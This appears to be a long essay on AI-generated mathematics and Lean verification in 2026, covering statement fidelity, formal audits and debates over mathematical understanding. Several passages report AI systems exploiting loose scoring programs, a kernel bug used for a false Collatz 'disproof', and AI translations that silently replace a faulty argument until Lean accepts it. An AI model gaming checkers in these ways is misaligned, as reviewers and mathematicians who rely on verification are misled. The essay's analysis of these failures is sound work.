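Some experiments have isolated the effect of the reward. When Aggarwal and colleagues stopped rewarding their system for provable statements, it used the Betti number b₁ less often, although the data and ingredients stayed the same. In the touching cylinders case, too, only the scoring differed. These systems are fairly small, and the experimenters controlled everything in them.

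In the same AlphaEvolve study, results also depended heavily on users' knowledge, even when the reward stayed the same. Georgiev and colleagues asked for small Nikodym sets, relatives of Kakeya sets, in a plane with q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. When they told it that a set could leave out about q√q points, without explaining how, it soon found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually reached the full amount. It also did much better with experts in the problem than with other users.

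Training data may explain much of what the large language models do. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that they were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Gowers describes experts who were at first amazed by a solution, then realised that a suitable person could have found it with the right small hint. Known techniques can still produce new results. Quanta Magazine reports that the first historically significant AI proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. A model that relies on known techniques would do best in fields with a large literature and many standard techniques.

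The models may also share strengths and weaknesses. A mathematician interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* noted that the few leading models tend to solve the same benchmark problems, while human mathematicians vary much more in their approaches. On this view, a model is a bit like one mathematician, who is good at some problems and bad at others for no deep reason.

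These causes are hard to tell apart by looking at results alone. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture, Tao (2026) argues that laboratories prioritized mathematical problem-solving because proofs are objectively verifiable, need no contact with the physical world, and come with a large, high-quality literature. The fields with the clearest reward therefore often also have good training data.

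The preference for counterexamples probably comes more from the systems' abilities than from the reward. Lean gives 1 for a proof that a statement always holds or a proof that it fails, so a reward based on Lean favours neither. A counterexample can be easier to find for a system that makes many guesses. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes this point about the Jacobian conjecture, whose counterexample was hard to find among many possibilities but quick to check. The rise in general proofs by October also suggests that the models had improved, although OpenAI may have changed its training or its choice of problems too.

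The reward better explains the shortage of answers to questions like Conway's. A model may be able to generate something useful about why the Monster exists, but no checker can accept it, so it earns no reward in training and is left out of counts of solved problems.

Gowers suggests two experiments. The first is to train weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature, give them a carefully designed set of problems, and see what the solved ones have in common. This would help to separate the effects of training data and ability. The second would test the effect of the reward directly, by penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends or for taking an answer from the literature, and seeing whether it then solved different kinds of problems.

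### Whether good problems are running out

If laboratories aim at problems that people already consider important, they may use them up faster than anyone finds new ones. Tao (2026) warned in a series of posts on 8 September that AI users were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". A good problem is likely to lead to further insights or connections, and is neither too easy nor too far beyond known techniques. Tao accepts that the supply of problems overall is infinite. Anyone can ask for the digit of π at position 10^(10^10), but the answer would teach nobody anything. He compares the shortage of good problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean.

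Mathematicians use difficulty to find such problems. A question that resists the standard methods but seems just out of reach is often worth studying. Tao argues later in the thread that AI has flattened differences in difficulty in many areas, and that no clear boundary has appeared between problems that AI can solve and those it can't. In 2025 he and his collaborators on the AlphaEvolve study had hoped for a similar boundary, with researchers labeling some inequalities "AlphaEvolve-hard" and directing their efforts accordingly. Tao blames the lack of a clear boundary partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies, which do not disclose their failures.

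Calegari is more hopeful. He sees the central problems of a field as the natural boundaries of what mathematicians understand, and their solutions as the way to new questions. There is some early evidence for this, since Quanta Magazine reports that techniques related to the first major AI proof solved other important problems within days. Whether good problems run out depends on how many new ones each solution suggests, and on whether anyone takes them up. If each solution suggests more than one on average, solving problems faster increases the supply.

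Calegari gives a historical example of how this can fail. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, and in 1983 he announced its completion, though one case took another two decades. Much of the interest in the subject then faded because the famous problem was gone, even though rich questions remained. Calegari wants mathematics departments to reward people who return to such fields, rework the proofs and look for what the solution missed. He also complains that OpenAI's papers are "atrociously written", which makes that work slower.

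OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the famous problems it attempted in October, and Tao states in his lecture slides that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after enormous computing effort. His September warning is about finding the promising ones. He writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would protect their projects but also keep others from developing the problems.

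## When the checked statement is not the intended one

People who hear that Lean has checked a theorem usually want to know whether the claim in the paper is true. Lean's check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions in the code and assuming the kernel has no flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't determine whether a statement is the intended one. That is a question of statement fidelity, the degree to which a formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant.

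The same manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. An AI can produce such an exploit without bad intentions, because a search for anything Lean will accept may find a loophole, as AlphaEvolve did with loose scoring programs.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* lists four questions to ask before relying on a Lean project, particularly if an AI system wrote the code: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the last two.

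### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The Xena post illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a definition only has to be well-formed. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 fixes the statement.

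People would soon notice this error, because no system could prove the statement. A system that is also allowed to disprove its target would find the counterexample at once and might report that it had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Suppose someone writes "for some n" where the theorem needs "for every n":

```
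def WeakFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : Nat, a > 0 → b > 0 → ∃ n ≥ 3, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement has a short proof. If a³ + b³ is not c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and n = 4 works. Lean would accept this argument, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove.

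Someone who knows Lean can spot either mistake in a minute because the statements use only basic arithmetic. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. In November, according to the Xena post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case. The theorem is that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof in October 2026. The file containing the theorem's statement uses over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means.

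If a careful reader takes 30 seconds per line, those 5,600 lines take about 47 hours, a little more than a working week. All 250,000 would take about 2,080 hours, or roughly a working year. Auditing the statement therefore takes far less time than auditing the whole code, but it is still a lot of work. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

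The post's best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof. But an accepted proof would not reveal a definition so loose that it covered extra groups, because the looser definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

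### The audit of OpenAI's October release

The Xena post also looked at 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. According to the post, the company seems to have published before some of the formalisations were complete.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions. The conjecture is that when one ring (a number system with addition and multiplication) extends another in a certain way, a number called the multiplicity can't be smaller for the larger ring. But the main theorem in the Lean code is a consequence that the paper calls Corollary 5.4. The post calls even that an impressive achievement, but Lean's acceptance of the corollary does not confirm the full conjecture.

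The other 252 theorems still need an audit. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena post reported that nobody had systematically run the tests, though its writer had no reason to expect failures.

An author can make the comparison much easier by listing the differences. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches statements in the paper with the Lean code that proves them, and marks which ones the code proves "as stated". It also explains the changes, such as a formal definition that requires every point of a network to have at least 7 connections instead of 5, which is harmless because all the random networks in the paper have more. A reader can check such a note in minutes, but might need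 days to discover the difference in the code.

### Does the code prove what it states?

The second question, whether the code compiles, mostly takes computing power. The third is needed because a file can compile without containing a real proof. It might use the placeholder `sorry`, or it might add an axiom:

```
axiom helper : Fermat
theorem fermat : Fermat := helper
```

Lean accepts this because it accepts every axiom without proof. If `Fermat` has the faulty definition above, the axiom is also false, and one can then prove any statement in the file.

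Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user puts the statement in one file and the proof in another, names the theorems to compare, and lists the permitted axioms. An AI system that writes only the second file can't make its task easier by changing the statement. But comparator doesn't check whether the statement in the first file is the intended one, so somebody still has to read it.

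### The kernel bug of July 2026

The fourth question became urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and that the supposed proof relied on this gap. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

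Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, and a corrected version came out the same day. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, the bug could have let Lean accept a proof of anything. According to the notes for the corrected version, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even against comparator.

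The standard protection against such bugs is to run the proof through an independent checker as well. The main one for Lean is Chris Bailey's nanoda, which did make the check that the official kernel missed. But a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

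Multiplying two checkers' error rates underestimates the chance that both will accept a bad proof. If each accepts a bad proof one time in a thousand, the product is one in a million, but that figure is right only if their mistakes are unrelated. Checkers may share code or ideas. The checker lean4lean, for example, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part from the kernel. An AI system that looks for weaknesses can also find one in each checker and combine them, as the false disproof did.

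Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel. Nanoda would have caught all of them, and Lean's developers have fixed them.

In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now came with four additional kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean. A third, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method never accepts a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory contains none. The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, and that version is the fourth kernel. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds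 to check all of Mathlib.

These precautions make a false proof much less likely to pass unnoticed. But all the kernels would accept the weak version of Fermat's theorem, because its proof is correct.

### Navier–Stokes: the written proof and the Lean proof

Even when the main statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a small example. The researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², a product that equals −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the claim without exposing the error in the original proof.

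They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code and described two mismatches. The first concerns an estimate for a smooth function F and a second function, G, obtained by solving an equation that involves F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m can reach. The two versions are:

- in the paper, ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

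The constants C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. The difference comes from the proofs, which sum different infinite series.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, part of an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound uses one measure of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply that difference varies in space. The proofs also differ at one step, where the paper cites a known theorem and the Lean proof uses another argument instead.

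Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not certify the written proof, which still needs ordinary peer review. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They trace such mismatches to the translation process, in which an AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, without being rewarded for keeping the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

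Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, give more weight to the theorem. These seven Lean experts have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also report that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release diverge from their Lean code, some significantly. The two groups therefore agree on the main facts.

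The Lean theorem is enough for a reader who wants to know whether a smooth flow can break down. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another paper cannot rely on the Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues examined, because it proves only the five-derivative version. OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for every lemma.

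Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can decide this in every case. But their result is about a method that would work on every possible text, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as they did. When they pointed ChatGPT to each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, though checking by hand took them much longer.

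Another gap between papers and code appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean theorem establishes one counterexample, by a different route from the lead paper. The six papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples. This time OpenAI's release note listed the claims the Lean proof does not cover.

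### Connes's rigidity conjecture: are the definitions right?

A dispute about another OpenAI result concerns the main theorem itself. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, but the algebra may lose some information about the group. For example, two-digit binary numbers form one group when added with carrying (01 + 01 = 10) and a different group when added without carrying (01 + 01 = 00), but both groups have the same algebra.

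In 1982, Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group completely if the group has two properties. One is property (T), a form of rigidity. The other is ICC (infinite conjugacy classes), which no finite group with more than one element has, so the binary example is not a counterexample. In August 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample that uses the same carrying trick inside much larger groups that have both properties.

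A paper by Nielsen claims that this disproof is invalid. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon in September, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also formalised both objections in Lean and concluded that the conjecture remains open.

Two proofs that a sound kernel accepts can't contradict each other. If Lean accepts both OpenAI's theorem and Nielsen's objections, the objections do not refute the theorem as the code states it. They could still matter if, for example, the code's definition of ICC or property (T) were looser than the usual one. OpenAI would then have proved a theorem about groups that do not meet Connes's conditions. Settling this requires comparing the code's definitions with the standard ones, and running more kernels would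 not help.

Other work supports OpenAI's result. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample, found mainly with AI tools at about the same time. Zhou, a specialist, also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties and explains why their algebras match. The paper appeared in August, so it is not a reply to Nielsen.

Even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's code, it would not follow that the conjecture is open, because there are two other counterexamples. Zhou's uses the same building blocks in both groups and changes how one block acts on the other, so an error in OpenAI's construction would not automatically affect it. Zhou checked selected parts in Lean, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal proofs, lists a conditional formalisation of the result, in which the Lean theorem takes some facts as assumptions.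 The third counterexample, in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, uses different groups again.

### One bad result or a bad library

When a system has a fixed target, a mistake in the formal statement spoils one result, and an auditor needs to check only that statement and the definitions it uses. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem is about whole numbers and powers. If an agent defined an intermediate concept wrongly, the proof either failed or still established the theorem.

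When proof is a guide rail, the system builds on its earlier results, so a mistake can spread. The worst case is a contradiction, which could enter the library through a false axiom or a kernel bug. The checker would then accept a proof of every statement, including false ones. In the earlier example of n² + n + 41, the search would return the false claim that the formula always gives a prime. The system might then use that claim to prove others, and no result that depended on the contradiction could be trusted.

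A wrong definition does less damage but is harder to notice. Suppose a library defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, which includes 1. A system could still prove that there are infinitely many primes, but not that whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A mathematician who expected that theorem would discover the mistake, but a system that explores freely might store the result that factorization is not unique and continue.

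Small error rates add up in a large library. If one definition in a thousand is wrong, and mistakes are independent, a statement that uses 100 definitions has about a 90% chance of using no wrong ones. For a statement that uses 1,000, the chance is about 37%. Reuse can also expose mistakes, since a bad definition often makes some well-known fact impossible to prove. But this check works only for concepts that people already understand, because nobody has a list of facts that should be true of a concept a system has invented.

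AI-generated libraries are already large. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a 16-million-line version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry, for researchers and AI agents to build on. The library links each piece of Lean code to the matching passage in the original, which makes the two easier to compare. If about 2% of the lines are essential definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups, one person reading 120 lines an hour would need around 2,700 hours to read them, or 16 months of full-time work. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, which would take over 80 years by the same calculation. He adds that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to such sizes either.

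Avigad and colleagues think a bad library would be worse than none, because it could waste millions of dollars, discourage better work and be hard to replace. They worry about usefulness as well as correctness. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. The code showed that the technology worked, but the other team found the code harder to clean up than to replace, so they threw it away and wrote their own version with plenty of help from AI.

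## Whether solving problems is the purpose of mathematics or a proxy for it

The sphere-packing team threw away correct code because mathematicians want more from a proof than an assurance that the theorem is true. In September 2026 this became a public dispute with AI companies. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. This came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which carries replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and Levent Doğan of LMU Munich.

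The argument of the declaration has four steps:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding.
3. AI systems can now solve such problems without anyone gaining that understanding.
4. A race to solve problems can therefore damage mathematics, even if every solution is correct.

The signatories think AI could speed up genuine understanding in mathematics, and they do not oppose its use. They object to companies using solved problems as a benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, and here it affects a whole profession.

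### Understanding as the goal

Understanding a proof takes more than checking it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a kind of causal story about which parts of an argument resolve the main difficulty, which are new and which are routine. A reader who knows this can guess whether the argument would work on other problems and can often repair a small mistake in it.

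Induction proves the earlier claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One can also arrange n² dots in a square and add a border of 2n + 1 dots along two adjacent sides to make a square of (n + 1)² dots. The algebra is the same, but the picture shows where the odd numbers come from. It also suggests trying a cube, where the extra layer takes 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes. Lean would accept a formal version of either argument and return the same result for both.

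The classic case for understanding as the goal is *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote its central claim, that mathematicians are "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". Thurston's example is the theorem that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, which relied on a massive computer calculation, was controversial. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, but that people wanted to understand why it was true and the calculation did not help them.

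Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians. At one end are people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. At the other are people who want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and worries that the declaration tells many mathematicians, including him, that they have the wrong temperament. (OpenAI gives Gowers free access to its models, but has never paid him.)

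Jacob Tsimerman comes close to treating problem solving as the purpose of mathematics. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the prizewinners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he calls mathematics "very much a goal-oriented endeavor" in which truth and beauty are visible from a distance, but up close "you just want to win". In May he had written on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might give it up if there were no problems left for them to solve.

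These are facts about what motivates people, and a shared activity can have a purpose that differs from its members' motives. A surgeon may love difficult operations, but a hospital exists to make patients better. Gowers himself suspects that most of the signatories care less about individual understanding than about what mathematicians understand collectively. That narrows the disagreement but leaves the collective purpose undefined. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, sees no consensus on this. Some mathematicians want to solve problems, some treat mathematics as play or poetry, and some just want to know the answers. Litt thinks mathematicians are trying to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians.

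Tsimerman's case also shows that wanting to solve a problem can mean wanting it settled by any means or wanting to settle it oneself. An AI proof settles the problem but takes away a person's chance to be the one who does.

### Solved problems as a sign of understanding

Until recently, hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without understanding something new. The signatories add that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the argument for years, ideally until it fitted into a textbook.

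Even a failed attempt could teach a lot. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes, which are the numbers 3n² + 3n + 1 from the example above. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. Gowers noticed that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied differences, he understood them much better for having found them himself. Peter Sarnak, who supervised Tsimerman's doctorate, gave him one hard problem after another, more to teach him what made them hard than to get solutions.

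But solutions were never a perfect sign of shared understanding. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* retells a story from Thurston's essay. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The theorems were a sign that he understood foliations, but he was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind the proofs to others. Other mathematicians left the subject, and research on it collapsed.

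Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers for decades, and Doğan finds it odd for the profession to now blame machines for producing output efficiently. Doğan also sees no reason to have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. Both points are fair criticisms of the signatories, but they don't refute the argument. Thurston had already complained in 1994 that the emphasis on "theorem-credits" held mathematics back. If he was right, counting theorems is an even worse measure now that machines can prove them.

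### Whether AI has broken the link

Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that a four-page announcement accompanied the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis. At 120 lines an hour, one person would need nearly 70 working years to read the code. Length alone is weak evidence that people don't understand a proof, though, since the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem formalise a proof that people already understood.

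Tao had predicted such a situation in July, in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He said that mathematics was very close to having a major result that a machine had proved and verified but "no human can understand and explain". The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) lists the stages he described: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept the result as worth using, and getting it into textbooks. Tao considers AI fairly good at the first two.

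The later stages matter even to people who only want answers. Engineers and physicists mostly take their mathematics from textbooks, Tao said, and much of AI systems' success in mathematics comes from the same books. If solutions stop making it into textbooks, future systems may have less to learn from.

People can sometimes work out the idea behind a proof afterwards, as Pagano did for the Cohen–Lenstra proof. This took a specialist who had worked with the system throughout, and few of the hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release are likely to get as much attention.

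AI might also do the explaining. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also learning to explain them. Tsimerman is also sceptical of such limits. He told Understanding AI that people first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could solve competition problems but would never do research. Litt advises mathematicians not to build their profession around whatever AI still does badly, such as exposition, because AI improves faster than universities adapt.

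Litt nevertheless thinks that a machine that answered the most important open questions, asked better ones and explained everything beautifully would not produce human understanding by itself, because people would still have to study the explanations. In an earlier thought experiment, which Understanding AI quotes, Litt pictures a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides. A mathematician there would be thrilled, and would ask questions and work until the answers made sense. Good explanations would therefore make understanding easier, but a solved problem would still not be evidence that anyone had understood the solution.

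Nguyen objects that the standard of understanding has changed many times. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and later to computer calculations. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof is too long for any individual to absorb fully. Experts also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never understood in detail.

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) gives an example of how earlier changes looked to their opponents. In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel was so upset by the abstract style of a number theory book by Serge Lang that he compared Lang to a pig in a beautiful garden. Siegel feared that "senseless abstraction" would kill mathematics before the end of the century. It did not, which is a reason to be careful with predictions of ruin. But Lang understood his book and could teach it, whereas nobody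 can teach the proof in the situation that Tao describes.

### Whether more solutions can mean less understanding

A broken link between solving problems and understanding them does no harm by itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that mathematicians solve 10 famous problems in a decade and come to understand 9 of the solutions. In the next decade AI systems solve 100, and people come to understand 30. A solved problem is now a much worse sign of understanding, since the proportion understood has dropped from 90% to 30%, but people understand more than three times as many solutions as before. To show harm, the signatories need to explain why extra solutions would reduce how much people understand in total.

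The most plausible reason is that an open problem gives people a motive to think. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a small case that didn't involve AI. After leaving academia and founding a company, Bessis used a remark on the last slide of a talk to announce what he considers his best theorem. He never wrote down the proof. He had hoped that a young mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive to do so.

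The history of the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns special points in certain geometric spaces, suggests what could be lost on a larger scale. By 2010 a group based in France had proved the conjecture on the assumption that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. If a machine had then proved that hypothesis, the conjecture would have been settled at once. Without such a proof, Jonathan Pila and Tsimerman had good reason to pursue a different approach, and they completed a proof with Ananth Shankar in 2021. Along the way, Tsimerman applied tools from this work to another field, Hodge theory, where he and two colleagues proved a conjecture from the 1970s. If a machine had proved the hypothesis, they might still have done all this, but they would have had less reason to try.

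The same history illustrates Nguyen's claim that machine-made proofs extend the mathematical toolkit. The French group's argument depended only on the hypothesis being true, so any accepted proof would have completed it, even one that nobody could follow. Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now a job for satellites, and points out that nobody mourns the old skill. The comparison works for someone who needs a theorem to prove something else. It works less well for the theorem itself, because a navigator only wants to know where the ship is, while it is disputed whether mathematicians only want to know what is true.

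The signatories say that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop a student's skills. Those problems may no longer serve that purpose if AI can solve them in an hour. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he fears that the career they are training for may not exist. Gowers, quoted in Understanding AI, says this could lead to a vastly larger literature without any community of experts who share an understanding of it. He compares it to the old papers that nobody reads any more.

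*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a scenario in which mathematics stalls even though AI is better at it than any person. Universities keep rewarding papers and solved conjectures, so the best career strategy is to treat AI as a slot machine, having it choose conjectures, settle them and check the work. Hardly anyone reads the results, including the named authors. Litt presents this as a future to avoid rather than a prediction, but sees some early signs of it. Three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously in very similar ways, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model could complete it from a few key ideas. Activity on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers, has also fallen, but this is weaker evidence because discussion had been moving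 to other sites before AI could have had much effect.

Litt's scenario depends on what universities reward, so a different reward might prevent it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", comparable to what mathematicians have traditionally received for proving an open problem. But if Doğan is right that AI may learn to explain, a written explanation could become as poor a sign of understanding as a proof. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would judge people more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, which are harder to count but test whether the person understands.

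### What makes a proof a proof

Philosophers were arguing about the value of proofs long before the declaration. On the Standard View, an ordinary proof is rigorous if and only if it can be translated into a formal one. Some versions require the translation to be routine, while Avigad accepts that it may involve filling gaps and correcting errors.

Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean how well it serves the purposes that mathematicians have for proofs. It is not sufficient because a correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected with the rest of mathematics, such as Minimo's padded conjecture about groups. A correct proof may also fail to show why its conclusion holds.

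They draw on a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle can tell mathematicians whether any statement is true. Rav thought this would ruin mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. An AI system is less damaging than this oracle because it also supplies an argument, which people can search for ideas, as Pagano did. In arguing against automated provers, Rav also assumed that they cannot produce new ideas. That assumption is hard to maintain after the Cohen–Lenstra proof.

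The claim that correctness is not necessary is more controversial. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that a faulty proof can introduce a fruitful technique or reveal an important gap. They discuss the obvious reply that "proof" is a success term, like "cure". An argument with a serious error is not a proof, just as a failed treatment is not a cure, however much doctors learn from it. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that they cannot offer an example of an accepted proof that could not be expressed in any formal system, and they doubt that anyone could. They fall back on the narrower claim that no single formal system is compulsory. For example, Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradictions uses a principle that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic, but mathematicians still value the proof. The narrower claim is true, but it is no objection to requiring only that a proof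 be formalisable in some system.

The strongest defence of correctness is that pictures, examples and failed attempts can give insight, but only a proof can establish that a statement is true. A convincing explanation of a false statement is worse than none, because it makes people believe they understand something that isn't so. The philosopher Jody Azzouni adds that formal proof explains why mathematicians agree so well about which arguments are correct. Klowden and Tao give an example of a radical dispute that few disciplines could have settled so cleanly. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, which would have been a disaster for mathematics. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson accepted this and withdrew the claim.

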